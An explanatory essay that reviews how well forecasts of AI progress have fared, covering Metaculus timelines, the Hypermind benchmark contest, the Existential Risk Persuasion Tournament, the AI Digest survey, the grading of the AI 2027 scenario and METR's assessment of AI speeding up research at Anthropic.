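The forecasting website Metaculus gives a more continuous record, because its users can change their predictions at any time. In 2021, its median date for the first truly general AI was 2049; in 2022 it was 2037, and in 2023 it was 2033, according to *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In Harms's 2025 comparison, the site's median was 2031.

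The yearly figures leave out some large swings. On an easier version of the question, the median started at 2055 and fell to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3. It then rose by about 15 years, for what Alexander calls "approximately no reason," before dropping again in April 2022, when Google published a paper on PaLM, a language model much like GPT-3 that had used more computing power. ChatGPT and GPT-4 surprised the public far more but hardly affected the median.

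Other experts give later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel's forecasts from April and May 2026. The panelists forecast the arrival of an affordable AI system that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful desk work. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming they do, the median expert's date was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047.

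Those dates make the forecast look earlier than it is, because they leave out the 20 percent chance that it doesn't happen this century. An overall chance of 50 percent requires a 62.5 percent chance (0.5 ÷ 0.8) within the remaining 80 percent. The experts gave 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065, so the overall median is around 2057. That is ten years later than the 2023 survey's date for HLMI, even though the panel's milestone is easier because it excludes physical work. The two groups contained different people, so the gap doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

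The panel has also made short-range forecasts, which have looked too late. When the survey opened on April 20, AI could complete software tasks 1.5 hours long with 80 percent reliability, and the median expert expected that length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR announced that Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours. In an earlier round, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that AI would score 33 percent on a set of very hard programming problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent on one quarter's problems soon after that round closed, though later sets might be harder.

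### What a drift in the dates can show

Forecasters who keep moving their dates in the same direction may have been biased, because a well-calibrated forecaster's expected future estimate equals their present one.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 50 percent chance that human-level AI will arrive by 2040. They think there is a 25 percent chance of a breakthrough next year, which would raise their estimate to 80 percent. Without one, they would lower it to 40 percent. Next year's estimate will therefore average 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 40 = 50 percent, the same as today's. If they expected it to average 60 percent, they would already have reason to say 60, so a forecaster whose estimates drift predictably is failing to use something they already know.

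The rule allows for surprises, even several in a row. The forecaster in the example will probably lower their estimate next year, because a breakthrough is unlikely. If they face the same odds each year, they have a 42 percent chance (0.75³) of lowering it three years running, even if they are unbiased. Over time, the upward and downward moves should cancel out in total size, though not necessarily in number.

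Dates can also move later simply because time passes. If a forecaster gives equal chances to 2030 and 2050, their average date is 2040. If 2030 passes without the event, the average becomes 2050, even though they made no mistake. Someone who thinks AI is equally likely to arrive in any given year will always expect the same wait, so Platt's law does not by itself prove bias. Good's revision was larger than this can explain, because his expected wait grew from 16 years to 24. Since passing time should push dates later, the recent moves toward earlier dates are more striking than they look.

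But the longer record doesn't show a steady drift. The 50 percent date was 2040 in Müller and Bostrom's survey, about 2060 in the AI Impacts surveys of 2016 and 2022, and 2047 in the 2023 survey. The forecast date for full automation of labor moved 28 years later and then 48 years earlier. In a 2019 follow-up described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), researchers gave earlier dates for many milestones than in 2016. By 2022, most of the milestones that Grace and colleagues compared had moved later than in 2016. The surveys also mostly reached different people each time, and repeat respondents made up only about 6 percent of the 2022 sample.

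Since 2020, forecast dates have shifted more consistently. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, note that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved toward earlier dates. They think the agreement between independent methods strengthens the evidence. But the methods are less independent than they sound, because the forecasters read the same news and one another's work. If they all changed their dates because of ChatGPT, their agreement reflects a single surprise.

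Better evidence of bias comes from changes that forecasters could have made sooner. AI had already won at poker by 2022, so accounting for that required no foresight. Metaculus users also had little excuse for waiting until PaLM to change their forecasts, because researchers had published the relationship between computing power and performance two years earlier and PaLM mainly confirmed it. One of the site's top 100 forecasters complained at the time that the community had been "wildly out of line with progress in the field beforehand."

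The surprises have continued since then. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most and AI experts somewhat less, while the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. After several years of early arrivals, unbiased forecasters should have expected more of them, until progress surprised them about as much in one direction as the other. The AI Futures Project comes closer to this pattern. It moved its dates later during 2025 and earlier in 2026, as Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) had said they might in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.

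## Benchmark forecasts from 2019 to 2022 and what happened

Researchers have graded three large sets of forecasts made between 2019 and 2022, and in each set AI did better on most benchmarks than the forecasters expected. But the forecasters overestimated progress in computing hardware, clean hydrogen and machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air.

### The Hypermind contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts for four benchmarks from Hypermind, a platform where people win money for accurate predictions. The forecasters were mostly generalists. For each benchmark, they gave probability distributions for the best score any AI system would achieve by the end of June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

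One benchmark, MATH, is a set of problems from contests for top US high school mathematicians. Computer science students who tried it scored between 40 and 90 percent, while the best AI system in 2021 scored 6.9 percent. Another, MMLU, is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, at levels from high school to professional. The other two tested whether AI could recognize actions in videos and whether it could recognize small pictures altered to fool it.

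| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score by June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Google's Minerva model solved half of the MATH problems, four times the share the forecasters had predicted. They had not expected AI to do that well until 2025. According to Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, they had thought it extremely unlikely that any model would pass 20 percent by 2022.

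The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90 percent intervals. If those intervals were well calibrated and the four results were independent, two or more misses would happen only about 5 percent of the time. But MATH and MMLU both measure language models, so one surprise could have caused both misses.

AI researchers had probably expected even less progress. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) recalls that he and the experts he talked to also underestimated progress. In 2021 he had thought the Hypermind forecasts for MATH were surprisingly high.

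The size of the MATH error in 2022 was partly due to luck. Google published Minerva's score on June 30, the last day that counted. The previous record was about 7 percent, so if Google had waited a day, the forecast of 12.7 percent would have been slightly too high. Luck does not explain the next year's error. The same forecasters had predicted 21 percent for June 2023, and the best score by then was 69.6 percent.

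Better-paid forecasters made the same error on MATH as Hypermind's forecasters, so neither low effort nor the limits of Hypermind's website explain it. Some of Hypermind's forecasters may not have tried very hard, since Steinhardt offered $5,000 in prizes for each benchmark, an average of about $20 per person for each yearly question. The website also limited how wide a distribution they could enter. But Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record and an interest in AI, to predict the MATH score in 2026. The group used a tool without Hypermind's limit and still gave only about a one-in-four chance that AI would pass 50 percent by then.

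### What the MATH forecasters missed

Steinhardt did not know how the Hypermind forecasters had reached their figures, but the evidence published by 2021 suggested slow progress. The researchers who created MATH had found that accuracy rose very slowly as models grew. They wrote that if this trend continued, substantial progress would require better algorithms, not just larger models.

They were right about that, but the better methods arrived within about 18 months. Steinhardt (2022), in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, attributes Minerva's score to several changes Google made together. Google trained the model on extra mathematical writing and kept the formulas, which earlier web datasets had often left out. It also prompted the model to write out its reasoning step by step.

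The largest gain that Steinhardt could measure, almost 17 points, came from having the model attempt each problem many times and taking its most common answer. This works because wrong answers tend to vary. If a model is right on only 35 percent of its attempts but its mistakes are spread over dozens of different answers, the right answer is still the most common. Model size made less difference, with the largest version of Minerva scoring only 7 points higher than one with about a ninth as many parameters.

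These methods were omitted accelerants. A forecaster in 2021 could hardly have predicted all of them, but could have allowed for something similar. One reader of Steinhardt's results pointed out that researchers had tried only a few models on MATH by then, which was a reason to give a wide range. The reader also suggested checking how quickly scores had risen on other new benchmarks. Scores on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, had risen from 7.3 to 49 percent within a year, similar to the rise on MATH.

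### More accurate forecasts in the second year

In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for the following June, after an hour's discussion with his research group. They were more accurate than Hypermind's:

| Benchmark | Hypermind's median | Steinhardt's median | Best score by June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 64.1% | 73% | 69.6% |
| MMLU | 72.5% | 82% | 86.4% |

Steinhardt was slightly too optimistic about MATH and slightly too pessimistic about MMLU, and both results were well within his ranges. Metaculus forecasts were similar to his and slightly more accurate. Hypermind's forecasters predicted the MATH result well, but the MMLU result was again far outside their range.

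The forecasters could have avoided much of that second error. DeepMind's Chinchilla model held the MMLU record of 67.5 percent, but Minerva scored 20.1 points higher than Chinchilla on science and mathematics, which make up a third of the exam. A single model with both strengths would therefore have scored about 67.5 + 20.1 ÷ 3 = 74.2 percent. Hypermind's median forecast for a year later was lower. One participant knew GPT-4's score months before the public did and stayed out of the MMLU question for that reason.

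Steinhardt estimated the MATH score in several ways. It had been rising by 2.9 points a month, and another year at that rate would have taken it to 85 percent. But progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after a first big jump, so he assumed 60 percent of the earlier pace, which gave a score of 71 percent. He also listed improvements researchers might make and guessed how much each would add.

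A year later, he found that most of the improvements on this list had happened, although he had expected only some of them to. He had also forgotten that developers would train larger models on more data. But he had not considered that a new model could be worse in some respects. The system that set the 2023 record had much less specialized math training than Minerva.

The second year's results are encouraging, but they cover only two benchmarks, and Steinhardt was judging forecasts that included his own. He had thought that experts underestimated progress even more than generalists did, but he had based this on casual conversations. He suspected that experts do better when they have to write down a number and can win something for being right. Experts who volunteer a forecast may also be better informed than those who don't. Forecasts for 2025 were also mostly close to the actual results,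 according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

### Opposite errors on Metaculus

In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned a larger set of 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, with prizes for accuracy. Their time horizons ranged from six months to more than six years. Open Philanthropy (2023) published an analysis by Javier Prieto of the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023.

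For each question, Prieto took the site's combined forecast at closing time and found the percentile at which the true value fell. He arranged the scales so that a high percentile always meant faster progress than expected. If forecasts are well calibrated, a tenth of the results should fall in each tenth of the scale. He checked this with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the actual and expected shares of results below any percentile. The gap was small enough to be due to chance, so he found no evidence of an overall bias.

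This test can easily miss a moderate bias. With 69 independent questions, the gap must reach about 16 percentage points to be significant at the usual 5 percent level. If the forecasters had underestimated progress on 60 percent of the questions, 40 percent of the results would fall below the median forecast instead of 50 percent. This 10-point gap would often be too small to detect.

Opposite errors can also cancel out. If every benchmark result fell in the top half of its forecast and every other result fell in the bottom half, the whole set could still look perfectly calibrated. When Prieto separated the questions by subject, he found errors in both directions:

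| Subject | Example | What forecasters did |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Best score on a language or image test | Underestimated progress |
| Computing hardware | Chip performance per dollar | Overestimated progress |
| Publications | Number of new papers in a field | Overestimated progress |
| Economic indicators | Market value of technology companies | Overestimated slightly, perhaps by chance |

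The contrast between the benchmark questions and those on hardware and publications was too large to be a likely result of chance. It could mean that AI improves quickly on well-defined tests while its effects on the world lag behind, but Prieto had doubts about this. Some of the hardware questions were about the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations rather than AI. The number of papers that appear in six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on how fast a field is growing. Most of the questions also resolved before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

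The largest hardware errors came from a jump in the price of graphics chips. In the comments under *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023), another posting of his analysis, Prieto blamed the jump on pandemic supply problems and demand from cryptocurrency miners. These were real blockers that few people would have predicted, but they were temporary. Prieto was about 80 percent confident that Metaculus had underestimated benchmark progress up to that point, but he did not assume that it would keep doing so, because forecasters could learn from the error, as he had.

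The forecasts were also not very accurate. They typically gave the true answer about 1.6 times the probability it would have had if all possible answers were equally likely, compared with about 4.5 times for all numerical questions on Metaculus. (These ratios correspond to base-2 log scores of 0.70 and 2.17.) A Metaculus employee objected that the comparison was unfair because many of the AI questions had closed more than a year before their answers came in, which is unusual for the site. *Exploring Metaculus's AI track record*, a review of 152 AI questions, found that the site's forecasts clearly beat naive baselines.

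Overconfidence was part of the problem. When the forecasters expected too much progress, the result was more likely to fall below their 10th percentile than between their 10th and 50th. With well-calibrated forecasts, results would fall between the 10th and 50th percentiles four times as often as below the 10th.

### Earlier evidence that forecasts were too early

Two years before Prieto's analysis, Charles Dillon, a volunteer for Rethink Priorities, found weak evidence of a bias in the opposite direction. *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* (Dillon 2021) used the community's forecast from a quarter of the way through each question's lifetime, before the answer could become obvious.

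The main evidence came from 41 yes-or-no questions about whether a development would happen by a certain date. The typical forecasts implied that about 17 of the developments would happen, but only 11 did. If those forecasts had been right and the questions independent, there would have been a 2.5 percent chance of 11 or fewer happening. The more cautious participants' forecasts implied about 14, which would have made the chance 25 percent. Both percentages are probably too low, because progress in one area of AI often comes with progress in others.

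Dillon also examined 16 numerical questions. Progress was faster than expected on eight and slower on eight, so the forecasts showed no bias in either direction. But only two results fell in the middle half of their forecast distributions, where about eight should have been, which is strong evidence that the forecasters were too confident.

Questions that asked for a date were harder to interpret. Seven of the 41 had answers, and six of those events had come early, partly because questions about late events stay open. Dillon therefore also looked at the five events that the community had given at least a 75 percent chance of happening by then. Only two had happened, though a third arguably should have counted.

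The yes-or-no questions may have favored answers that suggested slow progress, for reasons unrelated to what AI could do. Half of them lasted 77 days or less. Some developments did not count because nobody seemed to have attempted them, and one did not count because the researchers had not submitted their result to a journal, which the question required. Predicting whether someone will finish a particular task within a few weeks is more like predicting when a student will hand in a thesis than like extending a trend in benchmark scores.

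Eli Lifland, who had taken part in the Hypermind contest, cited Dillon's result in a discussion under his *Personal forecasting retrospective*. He thought people should not change their views too much because of MATH and MMLU, although they were more relevant than the average Metaculus question. Prieto found the same error across a wider range of benchmarks, which weakens this argument.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

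The third set comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, which ran from June to October and covered the largest risks facing humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters and the rest were experts. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but other accounts give slightly more superforecasters than experts.

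*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how superforecasters and experts first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate groups. Each group of superforecasters then merged with a group of experts, debated again and submitted new forecasts. The organizers rewarded accuracy and explanations that helped others improve their forecasts.

Four of the outcomes that the institute has scored measured AI progress. Three were benchmark results, on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of reading long passages. The fourth was the gold-medal performance at the mathematical olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probability that each group had given to what happened:

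| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the experts gave the actual outcomes about two and a half times as much probability as the other group did. An event with a 25 percent chance is not very surprising on its own. The evidence for a bias is that all four outcomes were surprising in the same direction, but this evidence is weaker if they had a common cause.

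In the first round, the superforecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55 percent, when Minerva had just reached 50 percent or was about to. Steinhardt thought that they had failed to predict Minerva and that the experts may simply have heard about it in time. The superforecasters raised their forecasts later in the tournament, and at least one participant cited the Hypermind results as "a warning to not underestimate future progress," but the group's final forecasts were still too low.

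In August 2023, before anyone knew the 2024 scores, Steinhardt compared both groups' final forecasts with newer ones from Metaculus. Metaculus users saw a 50 percent chance that the MMLU score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 30 percent chance that it would exceed the experts'. Each group had put that chance at 5 percent. The experts' ranges were therefore probably too narrow as well, even though their central estimates were better.

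### Training costs and the effect of debate

Like the superforecasters, the experts expected the cost of the largest training runs to grow slowly. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, they predicted growth of about 6 to 20 percent a year, while Epoch estimated 34 to 91 percent. The experts' forecast includes answers from people who didn't specialize in AI, because too few AI specialists answered the question for a separate estimate.

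Debate seems to have made the experts' cost forecasts worse. A reader who looked through the tournament's full results for Planned Obsolescence noted that the experts had started with much higher figures than the superforecasters. After discussion, the experts lowered their figures by more than the superforecasters raised theirs. Another reader suspected that superforecasters defer to one another too much. That is only an impression, but an expert who is right about an unfamiliar trend could easily defer to a group with a better general record.

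Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters about these risks, especially those from AI in the long run. After four months of discussion, neither group had substantially changed the other's views.

### Climate technology and simple rules

The tournament's climate results were the reverse of its AI results. Both groups expected two clean technologies to progress faster than they did:

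| Measure in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Climate experts' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, in tons | 320,000 | 600,000 | 10,000 |

The superforecasters answered the questions on both AI and climate technology, so a general tendency to expect slow or fast progress cannot explain their errors. The two fields had different experts, but both groups of experts predicted faster progress than the superforecasters did. This made the experts more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology, which may help explain why experts and superforecasters had nearly the same accuracy across all 38 scored questions.

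The fields may differ because air capture, like fusion, depends on building large plants, while a single laboratory can raise a benchmark score by training or prompting a model differently.

Two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend, each did at least as well as the individual participants. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation. The participants still outscored educated members of the public by 1.82 standard deviations.

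The simple rules had an advantage because many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, explains why a good record on such questions can mislead. Suppose a worldwide catastrophe has a 2 percent chance of happening each year. A forecaster who always says 2 percent is right, but one who says zero has the better record until the catastrophe happens, which takes 50 years on average. In a ten-year contest, the second forecaster has an 82 percent chance (0.98¹⁰) of finishing ahead. Sempere adds that today's best forecasters may have adapted to a period of relatively slow technological change.

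The tournament offers some support for this caution. Participants who were more accurate on the short-range questions did not hold consistently different views about long-term risks, so short-range accuracy gives little help in deciding whose long-term views to trust. Another test will come in 2030. The superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by then that artificial general intelligence exists, and the AI experts gave 9 percent.

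Trend extrapolation would not necessarily have predicted the AI results, even though it did well across all 38 questions. In August 2021 the record on MATH was 6.9 percent, and larger models had brought little improvement. Extending that trend would have given a lower forecast than Hypermind's, and so a larger error. A year later, extending the trend with Minerva included would have given 85 percent for 2023, about 15 points too high.

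## How forecasters who expected fast progress have fared

Many of the forecasters who underestimated AI from 2021 on were generalists, or researchers who thought advanced AI was decades away. People who already thought it was close might have predicted more progress than occurred. Two groups of them made forecasts detailed enough to check. One answered a survey about AI in 2025, and the other is the AI Futures Project, which has revised its dates several times since publishing *AI 2027*.

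### The AI Digest survey

Around the end of 2024, the publication AI Digest invited people to forecast AI progress over the next year, and 421 took part. Most had heard about it through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. Epoch AI, which analyzed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, describes the forecasters as fairly junior. About 73 percent had worked on or studied AI, but four-fifths of those had done so for five years or less.

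Half of the AI Digest group expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, and 90 percent expected it by 2040. The researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey had estimated a 50 percent chance of it by 2047. Three-quarters of the AI Digest group saw more than a 10 percent chance that HLMI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

They predicted the best score on each of five benchmarks that test skills useful in AI research. The last column shows the actual gain divided by the predicted gain, so a figure above 1 means their forecast was too low.

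| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Actual score | Actual gain ÷ predicted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems) | 0.61 | 1.10 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.56 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.74 |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.35 |
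| FrontierMath (extremely hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.04 |

The forecasters were nearly right about RE-Bench and FrontierMath, but they underestimated scores on Cybench and OSWorld and overestimated them on SWE-bench Verified. They were much more accurate than the Hypermind forecasters were in their first year, and their errors showed no clear bias in either direction.

Of the few dozen people who explained their Cybench forecasts, some had not extended the existing trend and said only that the tasks looked hard. Others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, forecasters argued that companies were training hard for the test and that scores usually rise quickly once they reach the middle of the range. Epoch AI agreed with both arguments and was puzzled that the score stopped at 81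 percent. In its own tests, 87 percent of the problems had been solved by at least one model, but no single model had solved all of those.

The starting scores in the table include those of o3, an OpenAI model that raised the FrontierMath record from 2 to 24 percent. AI Digest added the new figures several weeks after opening the survey, so some respondents worked from older ones, which probably lowered some of the forecasts. The RE-Bench result is uncertain because it comes from one model on five of the seven tasks, and a rival model might have scored higher.

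People who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. The two groups were about equally accurate, though the later group did better by a margin small enough to be luck. A year of benchmark scores therefore gave little reason to prefer either group's timelines. Part of the reason is that people who agree about next year's scores can still disagree about what those scores mean. Epoch AI considers this a crucial difference between Ege Erdil and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, whose dates for advanced AI were decades apart.

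### Revenue and public concern

The same forecasters were much less accurate about money. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. (Annualized revenue is the current rate of sales extended over a full year.)

An outdated starting figure caused part of the error. AI Digest gave forecasters a total of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December the true total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth from the old figure. The same growth from the newer one would have given about $22 billion, still more than $8 billion too low, because revenue grew almost fivefold. Many respondents had assumed it would double or triple, as it had before.

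Misreading the question could also have lowered the forecasts, if people predicted total sales during 2025 instead of the annualized rate at the end of the year. Epoch AI doubts this because nine of the 33 people who explained their answers clearly meant the annualized rate, and only two clearly meant the full-year total.

The forecasters also estimated the chances that OpenAI would raise its ratings of the risks from its models, giving 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for models acting autonomously, and 30 percent for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. Many forecasters had doubted that a model could invent a new kind of threat, and they seem to have been right. But the higher rating also applied if a model gave meaningful help to people with only basic training, and they had not expected that.

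The forecasters made the opposite error about public opinion, expecting 2 percent of Americans to name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem. Only about 0.6 percent did, up from about 0.4 percent. Some had expected job losses to alarm people much more.

Revenue is the most surprising of these misses. Epoch AI thought these forecasters were probably more optimistic about near-term AI progress than almost anyone else, yet they predicted only about half of the actual revenue.

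### Grading the AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* made more specific predictions, including dates for company revenue, computing power and the speed of AI research. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the predictions for 2025 and put actual progress at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. They averaged within each category first because seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power. This gave 58 to 66 percent, while averaging the 15 predictions directly would have given 75 percent.

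The scenario was early on some measures and late on others:

| Measure | *AI 2027* | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified score in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading US company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

One of the scenario's most closely watched predictions, for METR's time horizons, is hard to grade because the curve the project published in 2025 contained an error and rose too steeply. By early 2026, the horizon for 80 percent reliability was growing only 0.66 times as fast as on that curve, but 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the project's original model that matched the scenario's dates. A critic could fairly use the published curve, since readers saw that one, but the model run is a better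 test of the forecasters' assumptions.

The scenario also overestimated how much AI was speeding up research on software and algorithms. Lifland and Kokotajlo attributed this mostly to starting from too high an estimate. After a randomized trial by METR found that early-2025 AI tools made experienced open-source programmers slower, they lowered their estimate of how much AI had been contributing when they published the scenario. They thought that by the end of 2025, AI was contributing roughly as much as they had originally assumed for the beginning of that year.

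In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the pace to between 70 and 90 percent, depending on the measures and the method of averaging. Part of the rise came from dropping the oldest predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. One of those, SWE-bench Verified, had been among the scenario's worst misses. The scenario's largest remaining error was about how prominent AI would be in public opinion, the same mistake that the AI Digest forecasters made. The scenario also wrongly predicted that China's government would merge the country's leading AI projects by mid-2026.

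The scenario's predictions were somewhat too early, but by much less than forecasts for fusion power or large-scale robotaxi service. The scenario also only partly fits the common picture of overoptimistic insiders, because revenue rose slightly faster than it predicted.

### Dates that moved later, then earlier

The authors' own forecasts changed more than the pace of the scenario did. Their dates moved later during 2025. By February 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. Six months later both had moved to earlier dates. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast the arrival of what they call an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding:

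| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three disagreed most about how late it might come, with 90th percentiles that spanned 40 years. They also stated for the first time that, in giving these dates, they assumed AI would advance as fast as technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. Their earlier forecasts had been unclear about this, so the older and newer dates may not be strictly comparable.

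They now had three ways to estimate the date. They could extrapolate METR's time horizons, the revenue of the leading AI company, or the speedup that AI gives to programmers. They preferred the last. In a simple version of this method, programmers work u times as fast with AI as without it, and the speedup beyond normal speed, u − 1, is assumed to grow exponentially. Kokotajlo's best guesses were that u was 2 in August 2026, that u − 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a u of 20. So u − 1 would have to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

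Kokotajlo had seen evidence for faster growth. In surveys of Anthropic's employees, the typical estimate of the speedup rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so u − 1 doubled about every two months. The group thought that employees probably overestimated the benefit and that the newer survey covered an unusually capable model, Mythos Preview. Correcting for that model gave a doubling time of about three and a half months. Kokotajlo chose five months partly out of deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, who thought the growth was slower. If he had used three and a half months, the simple calculation would have given November 2027.

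### Lifland's allowance for unknown unknowns

In 2025, the group's model gave a median of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder. Lifland moved the forecast to 2030 because the model might contain mistakes or leave something out. In the August update, Lifland wrote of this decision, "I'm glad I did," and thought 2030 looked more accurate than the model's date.

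Lifland adjusted the new model in the same way, but by less, because the group had tested it more thoroughly. Halstead also moved the median later for unknown unknowns, and lowered the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from the model's 70 percent to 60 percent. Kokotajlo, who had argued in 2023 that unknown unknowns should widen a forecast in both directions, moved the model's date only one month earlier.

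A new model may well have faults that all push its dates in one direction, and Lifland had found such faults before. That is a more specific reason for an adjustment than a general belief that surprises cause delays. But the judgment that 2030 looked right lasted less than three months. In November, Lifland and the rest of the group concluded that AI able to replace the best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. If it does, superhuman coders will also arrive before December 2028, and Lifland's adjustment will have moved a forecast that was already too late even later. Either way, August was too soon to call the adjustment a success, because the milestone had not been reached.

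### METR's November report

The new forecasts followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR employees studied how quickly Anthropic was improving its models from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models for the study.

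METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main published evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

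Other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said this might be because Anthropic's older scores were too low, or because its models depend less than its rivals' on training aimed at benchmarks.

METR then guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, "perhaps ≈80%." Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. But METR thought that causes other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025.

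Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to protect information that could help other AI developers. METR disclosed the redactions and said much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Lifland and colleagues converted METR's two estimates into one, a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI. This matches 80 percent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is about 1.7. The same conversion shows how much depends on the uncertain first number:

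| Total speedup | Speedup due to AI, if its share is 80% |
|---|---|
| 1.3 (low end of METR's range) | 1.2 |
| 1.4 (models from all developers) | 1.3 |
| 2.0 (METR's main estimate) | 1.7 |
| 3.0 (high end of METR's range) | 2.4 |

### An accelerant the forecasters undersized

A 1.7-fold speedup was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, which had been too early on most other measures. The group's August model had done no better. Even under Kokotajlo's assumptions, the most aggressive of the three sets, such a speedup had less than a 4 percent chance.

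The group had included this accelerant but given it too little weight. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains how large the effect on researchers may have been. Cotra now works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the redacted evidence.

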